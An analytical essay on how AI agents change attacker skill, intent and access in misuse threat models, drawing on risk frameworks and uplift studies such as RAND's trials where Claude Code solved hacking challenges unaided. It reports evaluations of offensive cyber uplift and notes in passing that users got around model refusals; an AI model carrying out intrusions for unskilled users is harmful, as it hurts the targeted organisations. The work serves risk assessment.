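# Attacker skill, intent and access when AI agents can carry out attacks

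## How threat models describe an attacker, and what changes when AI acts

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or preparing an attack with a pathogen. People who assess the danger usually start with a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. The possible attackers in a threat model, whether people or groups, are called threat actors. For a long time, analysts could assume that a difficult attack needs somebody who knows how to carry it out. AI agents have made that assumption doubtful. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. If the goal is a break-in, the agent may do the difficult part instead of the person using it.

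Threat models connect what an AI system can do with the damage that someone might do with it. AI companies have mostly tested their AI models for dangerous capabilities and added safeguards once a model passes a set threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, which also depends on how attackers behave, whom they target and what path the attack takes. The paper presents risk models for nine kinds of computer attack, which combine how many actors attempt the attack, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. It estimates the expected yearly damage first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers who use it.

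A threat model needs to describe the attackers as well as the expected damage, because different numbers of attackers can cause the same damage. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a certain fraud twice a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Expected damage is $1 million a year. If an AI agent makes every attempt five times as likely to succeed, damage rises to $5 million. Damage rises by the same amount if the agent doesn't change the success rate but enables another 4,000 people to attempt the fraud, though the police then have five times as many suspects.

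### What an attacker needs

Skill is what a person can do from their own training and practice. Ability is what a person can bring about with the tools they have, whether or not they have the skill. Someone who never learned French has no skill in it, but a translation app gives them the ability to read a French letter.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that skill and ability meant the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but their ability came from understanding the systems. The "script kiddies" whom such hackers looked down on ran attack tools that other people had written, and as those tools spread, the number of potential attackers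 grew. By 2019 commercial, criminal and open sources all supplied sophisticated tools, in what *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) calls a "grand cyber arms bazaar". Some attackers therefore had ability without skill before AI agents existed, and the open question is how much agents widen the gap. Schneier thinks they widen it a good deal, though he grants that AI systems still do better in the hands of skilled attackers.

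Intent is the willingness to attempt a given attack, given its expected gain, effort and risk. A bank's head of security probably has the skill to rob the bank but no wish to do so. Because the definition includes effort and risk, a person's intent can change when either of them does. Somebody who would never spend two years learning to break into computers might spend an evening on it.

Access means being able to reach what an attack needs, which may be a capable AI model, the target, or physical materials. Resources are the money, computing, labour and time that an actor can spend. The 2016 breach of the taxi company Uber shows the difference. According to *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026), two criminals bought the skill they needed by paying a programmer for software that gave them more than 100,000 working logins to companies' private code. This gave them access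 to far more victims than they had time to attack, and they had used the logins of only one victim besides Uber when the police arrested them.

Other groups may want to attack but lack the infrastructure. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* (2026) describes criminal services that rent out what a ransomware gang needs to lock up a victim's data and demand payment. These services make extortion possible for such groups.

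The Uber arrests also point to the skill of operational security, the practices an attacker uses to avoid detection, identification and capture. This skill has little to do with breaking in, so people can be good at intrusion but bad at operational security.

A capable actor is one that would have a realistic chance of completing a given attack if they tried, using the tools and access they have. The term deliberately leaves out intent, because most capable actors never attack anyone.

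### Capability combined with intent

The practice of judging a threat by both capability and intent comes from the study of war. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer, writing about the arms race, proposed that the threat one state perceives in another equals its estimate of the other's capability multiplied by its estimate of the other's intent. Because the two are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either estimate is zero. French nuclear weapons could destroy London, for example, but British planners do not worry about them because they do not think France intends to attack.

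Singer had a handful of known governments in mind, but analysts of AI misuse face millions of strangers whose intentions they cannot estimate one at a time. To apply his formula, they have to estimate how many people have both the capability and the intent to attack. That number depends on how capability and intent are correlated. Multiplying the average of one by the average of the other will mislead if the people who gain ability from AI are much more or much less inclined to attack than those who already had it.

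Working methods in computer security split the two terms further. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on securing software, rates a group of attackers on four factors, with scores of up to 9:

- Skill level runs from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for people trained in penetrating systems.
- Motive runs from 1 for little or no reward to 9 for a high one.
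- Opportunity is 0 when the attack needs full access or expensive resources, and 9 when it needs neither.
- Size is 2 when only a system's developers or administrators could attack it, and 9 when any anonymous internet user could.

Four more factors describe the weakness in the software. The likelihood of a successful attack is the plain average of all eight scores. An average below 3 counts as low, and 6 or more counts as high.

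OWASP averages its factors, whereas Singer multiplies his. On the four attacker factors alone, a large group of experts with every opportunity but almost no motive scores 9 for skill, 1 for motive, 9 for opportunity and 9 for size. A large group of highly motivated people with every opportunity but no skill scores 1, 9, 9 and 9. Both average 7, which is high, whereas multiplying would let the single low score reduce the result much more. Multiplying seems better for judging who will attack, because strong skills do not make up for having no wish to attack. OWASP lets users weight the factors, but in a weighted average high scores can still offset a low one.

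The skill factor has caused the most argument. OWASP now opens its page with a disclaimer about years of debate over it and points readers to other methods. A contributor to an old discussion page, OWASP's *Talk:How to value the real risk*, illustrated the problem with an attack so easy that a baby could do it with one click. Skill could score 1, because the attackers have none, or 9, because anyone could succeed, and the contributor preferred 9. The factor can mean the skill attackers have or the skill the attack requires, and the two differ more when tools do the work for people.

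OWASP's current method would count an AI agent as a feature of the target, because "automated tools available" is the top score for how easily attackers can find a weakness and for how easily they can exploit it. In OWASP's own worked example, raising both scores to 9 increases the overall likelihood score only from 4.375 to 5.5, which is still medium.

### The OC scale

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how to stop thieves from copying the files that make up an advanced AI model. They defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and described each by the largest operation that belongs in it.

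| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
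| OC4: standard operations of leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations of leading states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The levels describe operations, so the same people can appear at more than one level. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target, and some experienced hackers count as OC1 for the same reason.

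The RAND report acknowledges that it combines funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure into a single scale. That is reasonable as long as these factors rise together, and mostly they have. A team with the expertise of ten professionals tended to have the money and equipment of a ten-person professional team. Insiders were an exception from the start, ranked at OC3 alongside crime syndicates despite having far less money and expertise, because they already have access.

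An amateur with a strong agent is harder to place. The table has no row for someone who has a few days and $1,000, as at OC1, but whose agent may come close to the technical expertise of OC3. The estimates that go with the scale don't help much either. The experts RAND consulted gave an OC1 attacker at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw in an average technology company, and an OC3 attacker 60 to 80%. These estimates don't separate the effect of expertise, which an agent might supply, from that of money and months of work. They also partly reflect intent, since they count whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks.

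Some newer risk scores include the AI's contribution as a separate component. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a risk score for people who misuse its models, with one component for the actor's threat profile and another for the model's contribution to the harm they asked for.

### Advice and execution

Such a contribution is usually called uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one definition, which compares people's ability to execute an attack with and without a model. This definition covers two very different kinds of help, which a harmless task can illustrate. Suppose a small charity's website has stopped loading because somebody changed a server setting, and the only person around is a volunteer who has never managed a server.

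Suppose first that the volunteer asks a chatbot, which lists some likely causes and explains how to check each one. The volunteer now has to log in to the server, find the error log, copy the relevant part into the chat, type the suggested commands correctly, and notice when the server's response differs from what the chatbot predicted. If the third command also takes down the donations page, the volunteer has to realise that the command caused it. The chatbot has provided information uplift, which is help that tells a person how to do something they must then do themselves. The volunteer no longer needs to know how servers work, but still needs some familiarity with a command line, the judgement to spot a mistake, and some confidence.

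An agent gives the volunteer execution uplift, which means it carries out the steps for them. The volunteer gives the agent the login details and asks it in one sentence to get the site working again. A scaffold, the software around the model, gives the model tools, memory and a way to chain steps. The agent reads the log, backs up the settings, changes one, restarts the server and loads the page to see whether the change helped. If it didn't, the agent undoes the change and tries something else.

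The volunteer still has to say what they want, supply the access, decide what to do if the agent asks permission to delete something, and judge the result. Judging is easy here because anyone can see whether a page loads. If the volunteer had asked the agent to make the server secure, they would have had little evidence beyond the agent's own report. An unskilled attacker can likewise see whether the money arrived but may have no idea what traces the agent left, so operational security could be the area where their lack of skill continues to matter longest.

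Execution uplift does not always create new attackers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) separates capability uplift, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. An agent that lets the volunteer repair one server provides capability uplift. If the same agent lets a professional who could already do the work repair two hundred in an afternoon, that is throughput uplift. The pair who robbed Uber would have gained mainly in throughput.

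Tests of misuse do not always measure both kinds of help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group works with a model, another works without it, and a third spends a day without it and then a day with it. Assessors score the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Because nobody carries out the plans, a large gain on such a test is good evidence of information uplift but weak evidence that the same people could follow their own plans.

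In biology that gap is wide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their expertise and ability to carry out the physical work. It recommends that evaluators measure planning, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. A model cannot do laboratory work unless somebody connects it to the equipment. A computer intrusion can take place entirely in software, so execution uplift can extend to much more of the attack, and most of the evidence about such uplift comes from intrusion.

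Rodriguez and colleagues list time, expertise, tools and infrastructure as the traditional requirements for advanced attacks. An agent might provide most of the expertise and save a good part of the time, but other things could still limit who attacks. Perhaps few people want to attack anyone, in which case intent is the binding constraint, meaning that there would be more attacks if more people wanted to carry them out. Or plenty of people want to, but they cannot get a capable model, reach a target worth attacking, or collect the money without getting caught. Agents may also replace less skill than the charity's server suggests, since nobody was defending that server. The binding constraint may well differ between a bored teenager, an extortion gang and someone trying to grow a pathogen.

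## What it means for skill to be the binding constraint

A requirement is a binding constraint if relaxing it, with everything else held fixed, would increase the number of attacks. The idea comes from mathematical optimisation, and economists use it in a similar way. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to handing poor countries long lists of reforms. They advised governments to look for the obstacle whose removal would do most for growth, which need not be the biggest obstacle. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing might achieve almost nothing if local firms see little worth investing in.

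Breaking into a hospital's network may take a lot of skill, but a lack of skill isn't necessarily what keeps such break-ins rare. The binding constraint depends on the potential attacker. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. If a tester has no wish to harm anyone, the binding constraint is intent, and better tools won't produce an attack. For a malicious novice, it is skill. Most people lack both the skill and the wish to attack, so neither constraint binds on its own, because removing one leaves the other in place.

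### A thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people all have access to a target and to whatever tools exist. Each person attacks once if they are both able and willing, and at first only skilled people are able.

| | Willing | Unwilling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Unskilled | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose ten people want to carry out an attack, but only one has the skill to do it. If an AI agent can then do all the skilled work, the other nine can attack too, and the number of attackers rises from one to ten. An even better agent adds no attackers, because everyone who wants to attack already can. Doubling the number of willing people from ten to twenty would now add ten attackers. Before the agent arrived, it would have added only about one, because nine in ten of the newly willing people would have lacked the skill.

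Skill and intent were both binding constraints before the agent arrived, skill for 9 people and intent for 99. If all 99 unwilling professionals had turned malicious, there would have been 100 attackers, far more than the agent produced. Nobody expects that to happen, whereas a new tool can remove a skill requirement within a year or two. When people call skill *the* binding constraint, they are usually also judging that skill is the requirement likely to change.

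The result depends on how many of the willing people are already skilled. In the table, 1 in 100 people is willing, among both the skilled and the unskilled. If all ten willing people had already been skilled, the agent would have added no attackers.

Skill also comes in degrees. Suppose the attack requires a skill of 7 on a ten-point scale and the novices have 2. An agent that raises them to 5 adds no attackers, while one that raises them to 7 adds nine attackers. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted expected a similar pattern in one step of a ransomware attack, with weaker AI helping little and stronger AI helping much more.

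### Gates and products

The table is a gate model, in which a person attacks only if they meet every requirement. Skill beyond what the attack requires makes no difference.

Risk models often multiply instead. The four factors that Murray and colleagues combine form a product:

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

If any one of the four factors rises by 10%, expected damage rises by 10%, so no factor is binding in a way that the others are not. The same property appears when Murray and colleagues divide an increase in risk among the factors. They apply Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to the logarithm of the risk. Each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew. If AI doubles both the number of actors and the probability of success, each gets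 half the credit, whether the probability rose from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

When factors are multiplied together, calling one of them binding can only mean that it can increase by the largest proportion. A success probability of 80% can rise by at most a quarter, to 100%, while the number of actors might grow tenfold.

The steps within an attack also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Murray and colleagues treat every step in their models as necessary and multiply the probabilities, each one conditional on success in the step before. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of five steps and a 1% chance at the sixth. The overall chance is about 0.6%. Perfecting the five easy steps raises it only to 1%, whereas raising the hard step to 90% brings it to 53%. A step that nearly always fails therefore limits the whole attack. Rodriguez and colleagues look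 for these steps when they evaluate AI. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), they use bottleneck analysis to find the most critical steps and then measure how far AI reduces the cost of carrying them out.

The gate model and the product can give the same number of attackers. In the table, a tenth of the 1,000 people are skilled, a hundredth are willing, and the two traits are unrelated, so 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 gives the one attacker. Doubling either share doubles the number of attackers, but the skilled share can grow only tenfold before it includes everybody, while the willing share could in principle grow a hundredfold.

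The product works less well for attackers who do not exist yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of script kiddies who attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If none do so today, the baseline number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. An analyst then has to propose a new number outright, which is harder to justify than an estimate of proportional change. This is a serious gap if the question is whether agents create new attackers. The gate model can at least represent these people as the nine who want to attack but can't.

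### Skill affects two factors at once

Neither skill nor intent has its own factor in the product. Skill helps determine how many people can attempt an attack, which feeds into the number of actors, and it also affects how often attempts succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper that sets out the method, separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each one makes, on the grounds that AI might both increase the incentive to attack and speed attacks up. A rise in the number of actors could therefore mean that more people are able to attack, that more people want to, or both.

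When an agent enables less skilled people to attack, the average success rate can fall even as the number of successful attacks rises. Suppose ten experts each make one attempt a year and succeed half the time, for five successes. An agent then enables 90 novices to make one attempt a year each, and they succeed one time in ten. There are now 14 successes a year, but the average success rate has fallen from 50% to 14%. The success rate alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how AI affected attackers, because it fell without any individual becoming less likely to succeed.

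Now suppose the experts make two attempts a year and the novices 20. The experts succeed 10 times and the novices 180 times, for a total of 190. But multiplying the 100 actors by the average number of attempts per person (18.2) and the average success rate per person (14%) gives about 255, which is too high because the people who try most often have the lowest success rate. More generally, Cox (2009) listed failure to adjust for correlations as a fundamental limitation of a formula for terrorism risk that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. An analyst can avoid the error by calculating the risk for experts and novices separately and adding the results.

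### Capability and the decision to act

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) more clearly separates what attackers can do from whether they choose to do it. It derives the frequency of losses from how often somebody acts against a target and how likely the action is to cause harm.

In FAIR, how often an attacker acts depends on contact frequency and probability of action. Contact frequency is how often the attacker is in a position to act, so it covers access to the target. Probability of action is the chance that an attacker in that position goes ahead. For a rational attacker, this depends on the value, effort and risk they perceive, so it corresponds closely to intent. The likelihood of harm depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. Capability includes the attacker's resources as well as their skill, so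 an AI agent would count towards it.

FAIR expresses capability as a percentile of all attackers and rates defences against the same population. A defence that stops everyone up to the 80th percentile, for example, fails only against the most capable fifth. If every attacker then gets an agent that performs as well as someone at the old 95th percentile, the same defence no longer stops anybody, so its strength against the current population drops to zero. Percentiles also become uninformative, because nearly everyone is now at the same level.

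The remaining factors are contact frequency, the probability of action and the strength of the defences. If targets are easy to reach and defenders don't respond, the main difference between people who attack and people who don't is the probability that they act. This is a good argument for expecting intent to replace skill as the binding constraint, but it depends on both conditions.

The agent would also change the probability of action. Because attacks would take less effort, a few of the 891 people with neither skill nor intent might become willing to attack. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest that a higher success rate might attract more attackers. In these cases, the rise from 1 to 10 attackers would be too low an estimate, because it assumes that removing the skill requirement changes nothing else. The probability of action also depends on *perceived* risk, so a novice who doesn't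 know what traces an intrusion leaves may go ahead where a professional would hold back.

### Where the constraint can move

In the example of the 1,000 people, intent must become the binding constraint once agents supply the skill, but only because everybody has access and the example leaves out defences and whether an attack pays. In practice, lack of access, defences or low returns could each limit attacks next.

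Skill could become binding again, at a higher level, if defenders improve their systems until the common agent can no longer break in. Nearly everyone who relies on that agent would then fail at the same time, except people who can add something it lacks. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, AI lowers expertise barriers, but attackers still need access to the target, validation and operational judgement. Attacks on industrial equipment also depend on knowledge of the particular site and the process it runs. Some of these needs are skills, so an agent can remove one skill requirement and leave another in place.

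Making money from an intrusion can be harder than the intrusion itself. By 2011 criminals were stealing bank passwords in large numbers, and researchers who examined one network of infected computers found 8,310 in ten days. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that passwords were not the bottleneck. US banks refund customers for fraudulent transfers, so they make sure they can reverse any transfer that requires only a password. Thieves therefore relied on recruits, called money mules, to receive stolen money and pass it on irreversibly. In the paper's example, a thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. The bank then takes back the $9,000, and the mule loses $8,100.

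Florêncio and Herley quote a Cisco estimate that there were up to 10,000 stolen logins for every available money mule. They also note that sellers on underground markets asked no more than about 5% of an account's balance for its login. If emptying accounts had been easy, the sellers would have done it themselves. The asking prices are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers had seen only offers, not completed sales, but they fit the shortage of mules. In that market, a tool that let another thousand novices steal passwords would have led to many more stolen passwords but few more emptied accounts. Skill could have been the binding constraint on password theft but not on successful fraud, so an analyst has to specify which outcome counts as an attack.

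Ransomware gangs can avoid mules by demanding cryptocurrency, but they still have to persuade victims to pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports findings from Chainalysis, a blockchain research company, that claimed attacks grew by 50% in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million, close to the $892 million for 2024. At that total, income per claimed attack would have fallen by about a third. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports from the same research that the price of ready-made access to a victim fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

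Cheap access and victims' reluctance to pay suggest that ransomware has a bottleneck like the one in bank fraud, though the evidence is mixed. The median payment among victims who paid rose from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Attacks also increased by half, so victims' refusal to pay seems to have limited the gangs' income more than the number of attacks so far.

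As attacks require less skill, low returns could become a more important limit on the number of attackers. Florêncio and Herley note that password theft has no barrier to entry. As more thieves compete for the same pool of money, the average return falls, and the pool shrinks as banks improve their fraud detection. Suppose the ten willing people in the table share a pool of $100,000 a year, and each will continue only for $20,000 or more. Ten thieves would make $10,000 each, so some would drop out until five remained. Removing the skill requirement would then add four attackers in the long run rather than nine. Competition wouldn't deter somebody who attacks out of anger or for a political cause.

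Access can also become the binding constraint. If only three of the nine willing novices can get a capable agent, the number of attackers rises from 1 to 4, and lack of access still stops the other six. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, because determined people could still get around safeguards at the time of writing. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

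Some of their experts pointed to another kind of access. Many ransomware attacks are carried out by affiliates, who use a gang's software and share the proceeds with it. These experts thought the hardest barrier for a new affiliate was getting accepted by a gang. The gang LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to manage without a gang, but some doubted that victims would take an unknown name seriously.

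If intent includes expected gain, effort and risk, it is partly right that all of these obstacles work through intent, because people are less willing to attempt an attack that they expect to fail or to earn nothing. But under that definition, almost any obstacle that a would-be attacker knows about counts as a lack of intent, which makes the claim that the constraint must move to intent nearly empty. The definition also hides practical differences. For example, a bank that reverses transfers faster can reduce fraud without changing how many people would like to steal.

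The claim is most plausible for attackers who only want to cause damage. Someone who wants to wipe a company's data doesn't need a money mule, a paying victim or a gang's approval. If that person can get a capable agent and the company's defences are weak, whether the attack happens depends almost entirely on intent.

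## Experiments on whether an AI agent can stand in for skill

The example of the 1,000 people assumed that an agent can do all the skilled work. To test this, researchers could recruit people with and without training, give some of each an agent, and count how many break into a test system. No large trial seems to have done exactly this. The closest are two studies that RAND published a month apart in 2026. In the first, people using chatbots mostly failed at difficult attacks, and in the second, an agent completed the same attacks almost unaided.

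### RAND's trial and its follow-up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND sorted the participants into skill tiers, with novices below technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

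The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and proves it by finding hidden text. RAND's challenges covered network operations, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three attack chains, each of which took a participant through a whole operation.

AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed a chain. The effects were mostly not statistically significant in any skill tier, so chance could plausibly explain them. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

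If AI replaces skill, novices should gain more from it than technical users, who already have some of what it supplies. Novices did gain more in the trial, by 18 points compared with 5, but the trial was too small to establish that the difference is real. If the two tiers were equal in size, each combination of tier and AI access had only about 39 people. With groups that small and a success rate of roughly half, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 22 points either way, which is more than the novices' whole gain. The difference between the two tiers' gains is even less certain.

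Safeguards may also have reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, and contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks in a chain. The trial found little "execution" uplift, but it did not test whether an agent could carry out the attack. RAND's participants used the models as chatbots and had to carry out the steps themselves, so both categories are mostly information uplift, not execution uplift in the sense used earlier.

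RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and they intervened only to deal with frozen processes. Human participants had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with chatbots and eight hours.

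Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. In the gate model, the skill required for these targets has fallen from a level most technical participants couldn't reach to being able to install a program and describe a goal.

The two studies don't show whether the newer models or the use of an agent made more difference, because RAND changed both. People used 2025 models as chatbots, whereas the agent ran on models available in April 2026. RAND did not report results for 2025 models working as agents or 2026 models working as chatbots. If a good scaffold was enough, novices could get much the same ability from older models, including ones that anybody can download, but if the newer models made the difference, novices would need access to those.

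The follow-up also had no novice participants. A novice could have typed its prompts, but researchers chose the wording, watched the runs and recognised when a process had frozen. RAND acknowledges that some people would find installing and running Claude Code daunting, though a chatbot can help with that. There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner breached 14 companies this way.

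Nobody defended RAND's targets, and operational security wasn't part of the task, so neither study can show whether an attacker would have been noticed or caught. A CTF is also easier than a real target because the player knows a way in exists and can tell when they have succeeded. RAND's researchers now want tests with active defenders, who may also have AI.

The figures slightly understate the time and money needed, because one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a finding in its own right, since a real system that its owners have only partly repaired could be quicker and cheaper to attack the second time.

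### The same models as assistants and as agents

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the comparison that RAND's studies lack. It covers 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university CTF with 17 newly written challenges. Participants could use an AI assistant with a choice of Claude models. Meanwhile, the researchers ran three of those models as autonomous agents on the same challenges.

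The most common approach was to paste the whole challenge into the assistant with an instruction such as "solve this", although most participants had expected to work with it by trial and error. The assistant suggested commands, the participant ran them and pasted back the output, and the assistant suggested more. The median time between a suggestion and the pasted output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands after reviewing them.

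These people added very little judgement, but the assistant still depended on them for instructions and information about the target. Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. An agent avoids this problem because it runs the commands, reads the output and writes its own next prompt. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

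The agents' results varied widely with both the model and the scaffold. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges the agents solved. The first two scaffolds are general assistants with flexible tools, and the other two are research systems built for CTFs.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security assistant | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
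| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 3.5 reduced the score from 11 to 3. Moving Sonnet 4.5 from the proprietary scaffold to Cybench reduced it from 12 to 3. Since either change alone lowered the score this much, the jump in RAND's results probably came from both the newer models and the switch to an agent.

RAND's participants had used Opus 4.1 as a chatbot. Running in Claude Code, it solved 8 of the 17 university challenges by itself. RAND used different challenges, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that some of RAND's novices had a model that could have done more if it had been run as an agent.

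The agents had some advantages over the people. They got up to three attempts at each challenge, and the researchers had prepared the material in a form the software could read. Experts set up the agents, as in RAND's follow-up.

### Where expertise still helps

Expertise also helped in the same competition. Of the participants with little expertise in either CTFs or AI, 85% solved one challenge or none, while 91% of those with little CTF expertise but a lot of AI expertise solved several. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, and counted more than five as high. The participants with high AI expertise had therefore practised on security problems and probably learned something from them, so the result does not show that being good with AI can replace being good at security.

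People with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for the less experienced. They wrote better prompts, and the assistant rarely refused their requests. AI novices received 91% of the refusals. Some of the weakest teams gave the assistant the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but this worked only 13% of the time. One participant with no background in any of the subjects instead kept asking the assistant to explain things. That person solved several challenges and came second among the complete beginners, so they used the AI partly to acquire skill.

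Expertise helped the best agent too. Its developers retried five challenges that it had failed, giving it hints and practical help. It solved two more and would have won the competition with 5,700 points. On one challenge, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that couldn't run in its environment. A person with experience of that kind of problem saw what was wrong and told it to try another approach. A novice might have thought the agent was making progress.

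The largest dataset comes from *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. It compares 120 teams that directed AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition in November 2025. The agents mostly helped weaker teams solve more challenges and the strongest teams solve them faster. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Their speed advantage grew with rank, and in the top 5% they finished challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams.

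The figure of 3.2 overstates the advantage for a typical team. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, while on a harder challenge the rates are 6% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, but the AI teams' combined solve rate is only about 2.2 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

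Hack The Box also ranked the teams by their competition results, not by training or experience, so a low-ranked team may have included professionals who performed poorly that weekend. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, its elite AI category contained six teams.

Its report emphasizes that the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team left the same three challenges unsolved, which suggests a limit on what agents could do in late 2025. But there were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, so the best human team was more likely to be exceptional.

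The evidence on ordinary teams' speed is inconsistent. The report says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Hack The Box's blog post about the results adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because their agents got stuck in loops. This fits what happened at the university, where people who didn't understand a problem couldn't tell when the AI had gone wrong.

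Hack The Box warns of a "productivity illusion" in which beginners solve more challenges without understanding the solutions. This is plausible, although the competition didn't measure understanding and a training company has an interest in the claim. It would be a problem for an employer, but would matter much less to an attacker who got into a system, because they needed only the ability to do so.

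Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's 2026 competition used agents, but cautions that this does not prove the agents caused the strong results. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that the teams with the most to gain from agents mostly did not use them. If would-be attackers behave the same way, the ability to carry out attacks will spread more slowly than the technology allows.

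Unlike these competitions, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, focused on real beginners. It measured how much code written by mid-2025 models helps low-skill attackers. The researchers built eight tasks that such attackers might realistically attempt and had experts check that each step was feasible. In total, 38 novices made 101 attempts, either with AI-written code or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71.

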